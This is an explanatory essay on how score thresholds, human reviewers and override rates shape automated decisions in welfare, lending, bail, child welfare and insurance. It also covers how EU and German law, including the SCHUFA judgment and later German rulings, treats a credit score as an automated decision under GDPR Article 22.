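Welfare offices that use risk scores to look for fraud face a similar constraint, because each suspicious case needs an investigator. Suppose an office pays benefits to 20,000 people and can investigate 1,000 of them a year. If it starts with the highest scores, the score of the 1,000th person becomes the threshold, although nobody chose it. If the office hires enough staff for another 500 investigations, 500 more people come under suspicion even though their circumstances haven't changed.

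The caseload manager can check whether that number makes sense. If an investigation costs $400 and finding a fraud saves $3,000 on average, an investigation pays for itself when the risk is above 400 / 3,000, or about 13%. The office has too few investigators if the 1,000th person has a 30% risk, and too many if that person has a 5% risk. At 5%, 19 of every 20 people investigated will have done nothing wrong.

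This calculation leaves out the burden on the people investigated, who may have to hand over bank statements, attend interviews or manage without payments while they wait. Valuing that burden at $200 per person raises the break-even risk to 20%. An office that pays investigators from a fixed annual budget has a reason to keep them busy whatever the risk, so it may never do the calculation.

### Who chose, and who could change it

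Executives had the widest choice. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would accept more harmful posts in return for fewer mistaken removals, and Meta's managers could lower a threshold for a whole region within days. The users affected had no part in these decisions and often learned the thresholds only from a leak.

Product and revenue teams had less formal authority, but they could still decide which refusals were worth the lost revenue. A vetting team may leave an advertiser alone even when its own evidence supports a ban, if there is a limit on how much revenue its bans can lose or if it needs agreement from growth colleagues. This caution benefits honest advertisers but harms users when an advertiser is dishonest.

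Mortgage investors never had to meet the applicants their guidelines affected. Lenders could keep using the 620 cutoff because the investors who bought their loans might insist on it, and those investors could leave it unchanged because lenders had organised their work around it. This made the cutoff more durable than Meta's thresholds.

A caseload manager may have the least freedom to set a threshold. The budget fixes the number of investigations and the model ranks the cases, so the threshold is the score at which the money runs out. The manager could ask to leave some investigators idle or to have more of them, but either request would have to go to whoever controls the budget.

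## How much does a human reviewer decide?

Thresholds determine which cases reach a human reviewer, who may then change many of them or very few. A fraud analyst, for example, may have full authority to release any blocked payment but hardly ever do so. The simplest way to check how much reviewers decide is to count overrides, which are human decisions that depart from what the score and threshold indicate.

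### Why an override rate can mislead

Suppose software screens 1,000 payments, flags 100 for refusal and lets the other 900 through. An analyst then clears 5 of the flagged payments, an override rate of 5%. The analyst may have read every file and agreed with the other 95 flags, or may have cleared the payments of five customers who phoned to complain and confirmed the other refusals without reading the files.

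The override rate also depends on how often the software is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants, a lender with a 10% threshold refuses 400 people, 316 of whom would have repaid. A reviewer who could recognise every good borrower would override 79% of those refusals. If the lender raised the threshold to 30%, the same reviewer would override only 60%. If 5% of the refusals were mistakes, the limit Deng tested for blocked payments, a perfect reviewer would override so few that the rate alone could not distinguish them from the analyst who confirmed nearly everything unread.

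### The reviewer's share of the outcome

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) offer a different measure, "causal responsibility", which is how much a person actually contributes to the outcome, as distinct from the role an organisation assigns them. For a yes-or-no decision, they define the human share as the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the software's output is known. The share is 0% if the output settles every case and 100% if it gives no information about the outcome.

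The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an outcome with probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the most possible with two outcomes, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If X is the final outcome and Y is the software's output, the human share is:

H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

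In the payment example, the analyst clears 5 of the 100 flagged payments, so 95 of the 1,000 are refused. Someone who doesn't know which payments the software flagged has H(0.095), or about 0.453 bits, of uncertainty about whether a given payment is refused. Someone who does know has no uncertainty about the 900 unflagged payments and 0.286 bits about each flagged one, which has a 5% chance of being cleared. Only a tenth of payments are flagged, so the average is 0.0286 bits. The analyst's share of the uncertainty is 0.0286 / 0.453, or about 6%.

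| Flagged payments the analyst clears | Payments refused in the end | Analyst's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 5 | 95 | 6% |
| 50 | 50 | 35% |
| 95 | 5 | 63% |

An analyst who clears half the flagged payments has a share of only 35%, because the software alone still decides the other 900. The share is higher in the bottom row because a flag there is a weak predictor of whether the payment will fail. If the analyst cleared all 100, every payment would go through, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

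The share is 35% whether the analyst who clears 50 reads each file carefully or decides at random, so the measure counts random variation as influence. A company could raise its reviewers' share by making their decisions less consistent.

The measure can also understate a reviewer's work. A reviewer who studies all 100 files and independently agrees with every flag gets 0%, the same as one who never opens them. The difference may matter to a court, since European law can treat a decision differently if a person took a meaningful part in it, but the court can't tell from outcomes alone whether someone did.

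The analyst in this example can clear flagged payments but cannot stop any of the 900 unflagged ones, however suspicious they look. Suppose the company also lets the analyst stop payments the software passed, and the analyst stops 5 of them while still clearing 5 of those it flagged. The number of refusals returns to 100, the same as without the analyst, but ten customers get a different result. The analyst's share rises from 6% to about 16%.

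Douer and Meyer's model assumes stable conditions and known probabilities. It gives an average over many cases, so it can't determine who was responsible for a particular refusal.

### When the best share is zero

A low human share isn't always a fault. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to an Israeli cheese factory, where a sensor alerts an operator when a milk tank is empty and needs cleaning. The factory loses about 5,040 shekels if the operator starts cleaning a tank that still holds milk, and about 750 shekels from the delay if the operator climbs up to check a tank that is empty.

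The alerts are correct 99.975% of the time, while operators estimate that they correctly remember which tanks are full about 90% of the time. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the chance that the tank holds milk is only about 0.2%. Following the alert then costs about 11 shekels on average, and checking costs about 748. The best operator therefore always follows the alert and has zero share in the decision. Yet two managers and a shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible in a scenario where a false alert ruined a tank of milk.

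A bank could reach the same result with a very accurate fraud model and reviewers who know little about the customer. It would then have no good reason to pay for the reviews.

### What people do with a better system

People don't necessarily defer to software that is better than they are at the task. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors who accept or reject items. The students saw a rectangle whose length gave an imperfect clue to whether the item was defective, along with a red or green signal from a classification system. The clue was clear for half the students and poor for the rest.

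Each participant worked with two systems. The more accurate one caught 87% of defective items and wrongly flagged 13% of good ones, while the weaker one caught 69% and wrongly flagged 31%. The researchers calculated what the human share would be if people used each system as well as possible, then compared it with the observed share.

| Student's own clues | System | Best share | Observed share |
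|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Clear | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Clear | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Students with poor clues should have left almost all of the decision to the accurate system, but they kept nearly four times the optimal share for themselves. They were worse at telling good items from defective ones than the system was on its own, so they would have done better by ignoring their clues. A reviewer can therefore have real influence on a decision and make it worse.

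The students also rated how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with poor clues gave themselves 4.3 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the accurate one. Across the paper's two experiments, felt responsibility closely tracked the observed share, although this comparison rests on only six group averages. The students seem to have based their ratings mostly on how good the system looked and less on what they had contributed. Reviewers' accounts of their influence may therefore partly reflect how much they trust the software.

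In the second experiment, 30 students with poor clues used two versions of the accurate system that differed only in their threshold. One threshold suited the task's rewards and penalties, while the other was so strict that the system flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of good ones. The students' share rose from 43% to 85% with the stricter version. Whoever sets the threshold therefore affects how much reviewers decide, even if the model and the reviewers stay the same.

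Unlike people who review refused loans, the students learned after every item whether they had been right.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of experienced staff. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has used public records to give them a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another report. Workers can start an investigation without a supervisor's approval, but they need approval to close a case without investigating if any child's placement score is 18 or more.

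For some time after its launch, the tool miscalculated certain inputs, often recording a zero in place of the correct value. Most of the scores it displayed were still correct or close. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those where the law required an investigation.

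The tool changed which families the workers investigated but had little effect on how many. Among cases that a correct score would have flagged, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow.

The workers also often departed from the score. They investigated 66% of the cases it flagged and closed the rest, although closing a flagged case required approval. They were more likely to reject a flag when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged cases. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons the score didn't cover.

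Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The results supported their judgment. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were about equally likely to investigate a case that should have had a flag whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

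The reviewers were much worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except in the top range. Scores that are too high matter more to a family facing an unnecessary investigation or a customer facing a false refusal. A reviewer who is good at catching missed cases may therefore be less able to protect people the software wrongly suspects.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations, which found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too light.

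Overrides in Allegheny County also narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases workers investigated. The gap was 9%, compared with the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced, according to a study by Cheng and colleagues described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026).

### Kentucky's judges

A recommendation can influence a reviewer even if it contains no new information about the case. Judges in Kentucky already saw risk scores when they set bail, the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. In June 2011, the state also began recommending that judges not require money from defendants with low or moderate scores. The scores stayed the same, so any effect had to come from the recommendation.

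*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares decisions before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, as a control group. The recommendation increased decisions not to require money by 10 to 15 percentage points for defendants with low or moderate scores. For those just below the high-risk cut-off, the increase was about 50% in the March 2024 version of the paper and 30–40% in a revised abstract.

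Albright's explanation is that recommendations partly protect judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that introduced it, while a judge who departed from it bears more of the blame. In terms of the cost formula, the recommendation changes how much each error harms the judge personally, even if the estimated risk is the same.

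Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessments became mandatory. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Albright's data end in 2013, so the two findings are compatible.

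A study of the judges' influence in 2011 would have produced a different result from one in 2016. A company that tests its review process only at launch could likewise miss later changes in how much its reviewers influence decisions.

Albright found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Judges' use of discretion therefore widened a racial gap, even though the same rule applied to all defendants.

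### Are the overrides any good?

Bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city offer some of the best evidence on the quality of overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason.

Human reviewers overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

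These figures show that the two measures of influence can differ widely. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Applying Douer and Meyer's formula to these rates gives the judges a share of about 90%, despite an override rate of 18%. Most defendants went free whatever the algorithm recommended, so knowing its recommendation removes little of the uncertainty about who went free.

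The researchers judged the overrides by how many released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again. A judge who releases more people usually sees more of both, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they used differences between lenient and strict judges, as in the earlier study of New York City bail decisions.

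On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and in similar cases, so a court couldn't tell the two groups apart by tracking override rates. Most estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to show who belongs in the top group, so a court couldn't give discretion to the best six judges and withdraw it from the rest.

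Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. This makes it less likely that the judges were pursuing a different legal aim. The results still depend on estimates for people who were never released.

Overrides can also lower the quality of decisions in hiring. Managers with high override rates made worse hires overall, according to research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that Angelova and colleagues cite. But some doctors who depart from medication guidelines may do so because they know more, so frequent overrides don't always indicate poor judgment.

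The wider evidence is weak. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also cites an assessment that found a serious risk of bias in more than half the studies it examined. The bail study included only 62 judges, so the review treats the evidence on what the best judges do differently as suggestive.

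### Would a different score have changed the decision?

A reviewer may agree with a score because both reflect the same facts, so agreement doesn't prove that the score influenced the reviewer. A direct test is to show reviewers different scores for otherwise similar cases and see whether their decisions change. Lee and colleagues call this effect "algorithmic sensitivity". If reviewers accept 40% of applicants when they see the higher of two possible scores and 30% when they see the lower one, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. Measuring it doesn't require knowing which decisions were correct.

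Researchers tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Deliberately giving some applicants a bad score would have been unethical, so they built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The models ranked applicants in tenths, from 1 to 10, and gave different scores to 73% of them.

The admissions officers seem to have reached similar decisions whichever score they saw. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing them the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Applicants with higher displayed scores were still much more likely to get in, so an observer could easily have concluded that the officers were following the model.

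The estimate is uncertain enough that the effect could be as large as about 1 percentage point. That would matter to applicants in this group, because only about 4% of them got in. The experiment tested the effect of seeing one score instead of another, so it can't show what would have happened if the officers had seen no score.

The university gave its officers unusual freedom to decide. No score automatically admitted, rejected or redirected anyone, and the officers could read essays and recommendation letters. A bank that blocks every payment that scores above a threshold, and only then has an analyst review it, shouldn't expect the same result.

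Experiments and field studies in courts have given mixed results. Lee and colleagues describe a trial in which giving judges a risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. In Virginia, higher scores led to longer sentences, though judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and relied on the scores less over time.

### When managers set a target

An employer can change how much reviewers decide without changing their formal authority. A disputed example involves nH Predict, a tool that projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, which the US insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. The patients in the dispute had Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run US health coverage for older people.

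Citing internal documents, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

Suppose the tool projects a stay of 20 days. If the target applied to each patient, the employee could depart from the projection by less than five hours, so approving one more day would miss the target. If it applied to the average across 100 such patients, the employee would have 20 extra days to divide among them. Two patients who each needed ten more days would use up that allowance. After that, the employee could approve a longer stay only by shortening someone else's or missing the target.

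Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on government criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit over the tool "has no merit".

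That reply concerns the formal power to refuse. If managers did set such a target, the projection could still have greatly affected coverage, because employees would have had a reason to follow it even when the official criteria allowed a longer stay. Whether this happened depends on how managers enforced the target and how often employees missed it.

The lawsuit began in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the tool to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). In February 2025 a judge allowed some claims to continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

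In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of what the plaintiffs wanted in six of seven categories, according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). It then reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the allegations about the tool were still unproven, and the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defence about insurance premiums (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

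### What lets a review change the outcome

Reviewers need information that the score doesn't contain. The hotline workers in Allegheny County heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could see the correct entry where the faulty tool had used a zero. An analyst who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing except a different opinion about the same facts.

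More information doesn't help every reviewer, though. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the judges who beat the algorithm gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. A company may therefore need to train reviewers in which facts to ignore.

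It isn't clear whether showing reviewers the reasons for a score would help. The Allegheny tool displayed only the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the fault if they had seen the inputs, but might also have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records.

Reviewers also need time to use what they have. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too heavily on decision aids. They think the hotline workers benefited from having time to inspect the records and from having learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who joined later might never have made these decisions without a score.

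A reviewer with formal authority to override a risk score must also be able to use it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend departing from the algorithm only in certain situations and with a supervisor's approval. An officer who wanted to recommend release against the algorithm therefore had to persuade a supervisor as well as a judge. Officers departed from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Judges, who needed nobody's approval, departed from it in 18%. The officers had a different job, so the approval rule may explain only part of the gap.

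Agreeing with the software should take about as much effort as disagreeing with it. Suppose an analyst has eight hours to review 100 blocked payments and spends three minutes reading each file, which leaves three hours. If confirming a block takes one click but releasing a payment requires a 20-minute report, the analyst can release at most nine. If 40 of the 100 payments are legitimate, at least 31 of those stay blocked, even if the analyst judges every file correctly.

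If the company instead required the report for each confirmed block, the analyst could confirm only nine blocks and would have to release some obviously fraudulent payments. In the same three hours, the analyst could spend almost two minutes writing a note on every payment, whether confirming the block or releasing the payment.

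## When does European law treat the score itself as the decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone, so whether a reviewer really decides also matters in law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

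A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. People subject to these decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

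The rule is simplest to apply when one company both calculates the score and acts on it, as when a platform removes posts using its own classifier. Credit scoring usually involves two companies, a score supplier and a bank. If scoring counts only as preparation, the supplier makes no decision and doesn't have to explain the score. The bank makes a decision but can't explain a calculation it has never seen. If a bank employee approves the refusal, the bank can also argue that its decision isn't solely automated.

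### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, on a scale where higher is better, and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

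The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets out three conditions, all of which have to hold:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
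- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, so it met this condition.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

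The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also reasoned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection.

The court treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. If lenders draw strongly on a score, producing it is unlawful unless an exception applies. SCHUFA has no contract with the people it scores, so it would need their consent or a law that authorises the scoring.

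The Wiesbaden court found that banks refuse a loan in "almost all cases" when the applicant's score is too low. The Court of Justice didn't examine how banks use scores, so it left other courts to work out what an applicant has to prove about a particular lender.

### What did applicants have to prove?

German courts disagreed about this for more than two years. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* compares their rulings.

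| Court | Date | What was enough to show that the score was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, regional | May 2024 | An abstract risk that it would be |
| Munich, higher regional | February 2025 | Specific evidence about the individual refusal |
| Bamberg, regional | March 2025 | The commercial use of scores, and letters from banks |
| Bayreuth, regional | April 2025 | A presumption, which SCHUFA could rebut |
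| Nuremberg, higher regional | June 2025 | Specific evidence about the individual refusal |

The Bamberg court awarded the applicant €1,000 and barred SCHUFA from producing and passing on that person's score by purely automated means. The Bayreuth court awarded €3,000 for several violations. Its ruling, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it. The court considered it very unusual for a highly automated lender to approve someone with a bad score, except perhaps for large loans, where other factors may count. SCHUFA announced that it would appeal all three regional rulings.

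The higher courts set a stricter standard. In its order, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Nuremberg court held that "a mere possibility or abstract danger" of influence was not enough. The person scored bore the burden of proof, and SCHUFA had no duty to fill in the missing facts (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). The Munich court held that Article 22 protects people only from being subjected to an automated decision, not from the production of a score (OLG München, 2025).

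The Nuremberg court also set a high bar for how badly a refusal must affect someone. It asked whether the contract concerned an important part of the person's life, and whether the person could get the service elsewhere, even on clearly worse terms. An applicant who is refused a cheap loan but can still get an expensive one might fail that test, even if the extra interest costs thousands of euros.

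The higher courts read the SCHUFA judgment reasonably, since whether it applies depends on how strongly the lender relied on the score. But applicants can't see how the lender used the score, so someone who receives a one-line refusal could have a valid claim under the judgment and no way to prove it.

### A presumption in the applicant's favour

Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the problem on 21 October 2026. In October 2023, SCHUFA had sent a man a letter listing every score it had given companies about him in the previous twelve months. In the scores sent to one bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain the difference. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most, and SCHUFA appealed.

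According to the lawyer Clemens Pfitzer in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the Federal Court of Justice agreed that calculating a score is a decision, even before SCHUFA sends it to anyone. But the right to an explanation arises only if another company bases a decision mainly on that score. The Dresden court had treated that condition as irrelevant, so the Federal Court of Justice set aside its ruling. The Dresden court must now rehear four such cases, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

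The court then made it much easier to prove that the score was decisive. Applicants have to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that the company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this. It reasoned that the right would otherwise be of little practical use, because none of the three parties has all the information.

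This departs from the stricter approach of six higher courts, including Munich and Nuremberg. SCHUFA also can't rebut the presumption just by citing banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves. As Pfitzer explains, the court found that this duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A bank might request a score and refuse the applicant the same day because their income is too low. The presumption would apply because of the timing, although the score played no part. The bank's records could settle the question, but SCHUFA doesn't have them. Since the ruling, missing records hurt SCHUFA rather than the applicant, so SCHUFA has a reason to make its customers record why they refuse people.

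If the score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data, how it weighs those types against each other, and why any scores differ widely. A list of ratings from "++" to "–" isn't enough. SCHUFA doesn't have to hand over a complex formula, describe every step of the calculation, or justify its model scientifically. If it claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh SCHUFA's interest against the applicant's.

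In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Beata Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but objects that people get this explanation only after a score has harmed them. Someone who wants to improve their score before applying for a mortgage can't use the ruling to find out how SCHUFA weighs their data. The man in the lead case may not get an explanation of his "base score" of 20.22%, because SCHUFA maintains that it calculated this score only for his information and never sent it to a company.

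SCHUFA has since removed part of that problem. In March 2026 it introduced a new score that uses twelve published criteria instead of about 250, according to Michael Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Consumers can recalculate it themselves, and they see the same score as the companies that buy it. However, only about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's older industry scores had switched by then, and both versions will remain available until the end of 2028.

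### A law that permits scoring

The SCHUFA judgment also left German scoring without a secure legal basis. The Wiesbaden court doubted that section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act provided one, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. If section 31 was invalid, SCHUFA's scoring would break the law whenever lenders drew strongly on the scores.

German lawmakers responded with a new section 37a, which is meant to authorise producing scores. An earlier draft in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, would have replaced section 31 with it, but the governing coalition collapsed before the draft became law. According to a motion in the Bayerischer Landtag, *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, the next parliament adopted section 37a on 17 April 2026, and it took effect on 20 November.

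The technology association Bitkom (2026) supported the draft's aim of legal certainty but argued in February that the draft failed to achieve it. Bitkom also opposed an absolute ban on using address data. In the Bavarian motion, the Free Voters group asked the state government to press for an early evaluation, partly because of concerns about the information people would receive.

A score can still be a decision when Section 37a applies. If the section is valid under EU law, it provides the permission that Article 22 requires. SCHUFA would still have to explain decisive scores, because the Federal Court of Justice held that the right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

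The Court of Justice also held that such a law must include safeguards against errors and discrimination, and a way for people to contest the result. Lawmakers can't set in advance one balance between the interests of companies and individuals for every case. A person refused because of a score could therefore still challenge section 37a itself.

### Two decisions in one refusal

In an Austrian case, the data protection authority examined the supplier and the deployer of a score together. A consumer applied online for a contract with the energy company Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it about a minute later. The company had used a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The privacy group noyb initiated the complaints, and the authority ruled on both companies in September 2025, according to the blog datenschutz-notizen.

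The authority reconstructed the process and found that nobody had taken part in the rejection. The authority treated KSV1870's scoring as an automated decision because the energy company relied on the score as a decisive criterion. None of the exceptions applied, since KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised the scoring and the consumer hadn't consented. KSV1870 may no longer use the consumer's data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless the consumer agrees.

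The energy company's own automated screening was lawful. The authority accepted that it was necessary for entering into a contract, but reprimanded the company for telling the consumer too little about it. The company could therefore automate its refusals, but its supplier couldn't lawfully provide the score used to turn this customer away.

If the same person applies again, the energy company could ask for consent, do without a score, or make sure the score isn't decisive. Using another unlawful score would be risky. PayTechLaw notes that a supplier's breach doesn't automatically make its customer's use of the score unlawful, but that this changes if the customer knows about the breach.

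A company that automates refusals also has to explain them. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give people meaningful information about why its software had rejected their credit card applications. The company had replied to them with standard text.

### When does human involvement count?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company can't avoid it by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) describes guidance from European data protection authorities that treats human oversight as insufficient if it is "just a token gesture".

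When the score comes from another company, the SCHUFA judgment gives a reviewer at the bank a less direct role. The Court asked whether the scoring was automated, and the bank's reviewer doesn't change that. The reviewer can affect the third condition, which depends on how strongly the bank draws on the score. If reviewers often approve people with low scores because of other information, the bank probably isn't drawing strongly on the score. If they confirm almost every low score without reading further, the score can still be a decision even though a person approved each refusal.

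Proving which of these happened is hard, and an override rate alone isn't enough. PayTechLaw advises lenders that don't want the score to be decisive to record how much weight they gave it and to show that other criteria mattered more. But a reviewer who followed the score can still write such a note afterwards.

A better test would compare similar applicants on either side of a threshold. Suppose a bank's reviewers approve 90% of applicants just above the threshold and 5% of those just below it, although the two groups have similar incomes and debts. The score is then decisive near the threshold, whatever reasons the reviewers record. If the approval rates were 70% and 65%, it would be hard to argue that the score decided these cases. The bank has the data for this comparison, and a regulator could ask for it, but an individual applicant couldn't make the comparison.

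Before the SCHUFA judgment, Davis and Schwemer argued that "decision" should include recommendations that lead to a particular result. They also give the main objection, which is that the word "solely" may have no purpose if a recommendation counts as a decision even when a person has the final say. Courts presume that lawmakers meant every word. The judgment avoids much of this difficulty by treating a score as a decision only when somebody relies on it strongly. A tool that finds similar past cases for a welfare official, for example, would fall outside Article 22 if the official weighed them freely.

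### Decisions made in stages

Most of the systems described so far have several automated and human stages. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) identify five complications in applying Article 22 to such systems, and they doubt that courts can find clear, fair and consistent answers for many of them. The SCHUFA judgment, two years later, resolves some of these complications better than others.

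A process can include human review for some people and still refuse others without it. In the earlier lending example with thresholds of 10% and 30%, reviewers see 300 of the 1,000 applicants, while software refuses the 100 riskiest on its own. The lender could truthfully advertise human review for almost a third of its applicants, even though none of those 100 people received it. Article 22 protects individuals, so reviews of other people's files shouldn't count. The German presumption fits this reading because it starts from one person's score and refusal.

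It is also unclear which step in a process counts as the decision. The Court of Justice found a decision at the scoring stage, and the Austrian authority found two decisions in a single refusal. The Austrian approach seems better than looking for one decision, because each company then has to explain the part it controls.

The judgment is less clear on whether a decision must actually harm someone or whether the possibility of harm is enough. The Leipzig court accepted an abstract risk, while the Federal Court of Justice requires a real effect. Requiring a real effect creates a practical problem, because a prohibition should apply before the company calculates the score, when nobody knows whether a lender will rely on it.

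Early automation can also rule out an outcome before a person is involved. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and uses a supplier's score to choose 50 for a recruiter, who reads all 50 carefully. For the other 950 applicants, the score ended the process. The SCHUFA reasoning applies to them fairly well, because the employer drew strongly on the score in deciding not to offer them a contract.

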